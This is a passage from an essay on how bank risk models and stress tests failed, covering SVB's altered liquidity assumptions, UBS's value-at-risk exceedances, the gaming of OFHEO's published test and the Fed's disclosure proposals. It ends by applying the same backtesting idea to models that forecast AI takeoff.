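At the end of August 2022, SVB's own liquidity test showed that it was about $18 billion short of what it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October its managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They also borrowed more and tried to arrange other funding, but too slowly. In April they had also changed the assumptions behind a long-term measure of interest-rate risk, which had breached its limit for years. They assumed that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to review them in 2023.

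The economist Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate that nobody needed a stress test to see that SVB was probably insolvent at market prices. This seems right, since at the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity and only $13.7 billion of CET1 capital.

The Fed has since tried scenarios closer to what happened. Ohio Society of CPAs' *Federal Reserve Board Releases the Hypothetical Scenarios for Its Annual Stress Test* (2024) describes two exploratory scenarios in which interest rates rise and large banks suddenly have to pay more for deposits.

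### Value-at-risk in 2007 and 2008

Banks' main probabilistic tool for trading losses was value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed only with a stated small probability. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. International rules treated ten or more of these "exceedances" in a year as a strong sign that the model was wrong.

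The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceedances in 2007 and 50 in 2008. If the model had been right and the days independent, the chance of 29 or more in a year would have been less than one in a billion billion. In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even a seven-standard-deviation loss should happen only about once in three billion years of trading, so it is far more likely that the models were wrong.

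The probability models were wrong mainly because they were based on data from calm years. UBS told shareholders in an April 2008 report that its value-at-risk (VaR) model had relied on the AAA ratings of its supposedly safest mortgage securities. Prices for such assets had barely moved in the five years of data the model used, so even huge holdings added little to VaR. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007.

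Even moderately unrepresentative data could have caused this many exceedances. If daily results follow a normal distribution and their volatility doubles but the model isn't updated to reflect it, the expected number of exceedances rises from 2.5 to about 31 a year. In a 2002 study of six large American banks, Berkowitz, the critic who wanted stress scenarios to have probabilities, and James O'Brien had already found that trading losses could go far beyond VaR and that the bad days came in clusters.

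VaR was easier to check than OFHEO's stress test, since anyone with the bank's daily results could count the days when losses exceeded it. By late 2007 UBS had had enough of those days to show that its model was wrong, but it already owned the securities. While house prices were rising, no one could check OFHEO's capital figure against actual results, although they could check the default model behind it.

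The record of probability models in real crises is only weak evidence against assigning probabilities to wars or crashes. A value-at-risk (VaR) model estimated from five calm years includes no estimate of how often housing crashes happen, so its failure doesn't show that adding one would have been useless. Barro had found the same problem in data on economic growth from calm decades.

### When banks know the test

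Banks adapt to any measure that determines how much capital they need or how much risk their traders may take. UBS's traders could build up mortgage securities because VaR hardly counted them. OFHEO's stress test was especially easy to adapt to. The law required that anyone with the right data be able to run it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Changing the model then required a public consultation, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were among the most powerful lobbyists in Washington. Frame and colleagues argue that publication turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model missed.

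The Fed is now moving towards more disclosure. In December 2024 it announced that it would seek public comment on its stress-test models, and in November 2025 it set out detailed proposals covering the models and the scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). Supporters argue that banks can't plan properly when a hidden model can raise their capital requirements from one year to the next, and that outside economists could find mistakes in a published model. The head of the American Bankers Association, quoted by Banking Dive, was encouraged by the Fed's progress. Michael Barr, the Fed's former head of bank supervision, opposed the proposals, partly because banks could game a published test.

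Suppose a published model predicts losses of 5% on each of two kinds of loan, but the true losses would be 3% on the first and 9% on the second. A bank that moves all its lending from the first kind to the second triples its true losses without changing its test result, and probably earns more interest. A secret model would make it harder for the bank to tell which loans the supervisor had misjudged, but publication lets a rival or an academic point out the mistake. The proposals are therefore likely to work only if the Fed corrects errors faster than banks exploit them, and OFHEO's record of correcting errors is discouraging.

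Publication may also make banks more alike. If they all adopt the Fed's model, they will underestimate the same risks, and in a crisis they may all try to save themselves in the same way, as many European banks planned to in 2026. The Fed could reduce the problem by varying its scenarios and announcing each one only after recording what the banks hold. That would stop banks from preparing for one particular recession, but not from exploiting a known error in the model.

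Some critics are more concerned about whether the test still matters. The 2026 results will not change any bank's capital requirement. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Banking Dive that a stress test without consequences is "a box-checking exercise". SVB's managers and supervisors had a worrying result six months before the bank failed, but neither acted on it forcefully enough.

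### Checking a takeoff model in the same way

Frame and colleagues separated model error from scenario error by running the model on actual events. AI forecasters can likewise enter the compute that labs actually installed into a takeoff model and compare its output with the progress that followed. The proportional model of time horizons would fit 2026 poorly, because time horizons grew faster than compute that year. Testing the model with a more severe chip shortage would not correct that error.

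A model that passes this check can still mislead if the forecaster picks the wrong scenario. The Fed could have had a perfect model of bond prices and still missed SVB's weakness, because rates fell in its scenarios. Similarly, a forecaster who tests only chip shortages won't find out what happens if a government makes labs wait between models.

The check also covers only the period before takeoff. OFHEO's model was estimated from real mortgages, but the relation between down payments and defaults changed when the housing market changed. Bank supervisors can at least look for such changes in other countries' crashes. Takeoff forecasters have no past takeoff to examine, so they can't know whether relations estimated while humans still direct the research will hold once AI directs it. A model could fit every year of data up to that point and still be wrong about how much a chip shortage would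 delay progress afterward.
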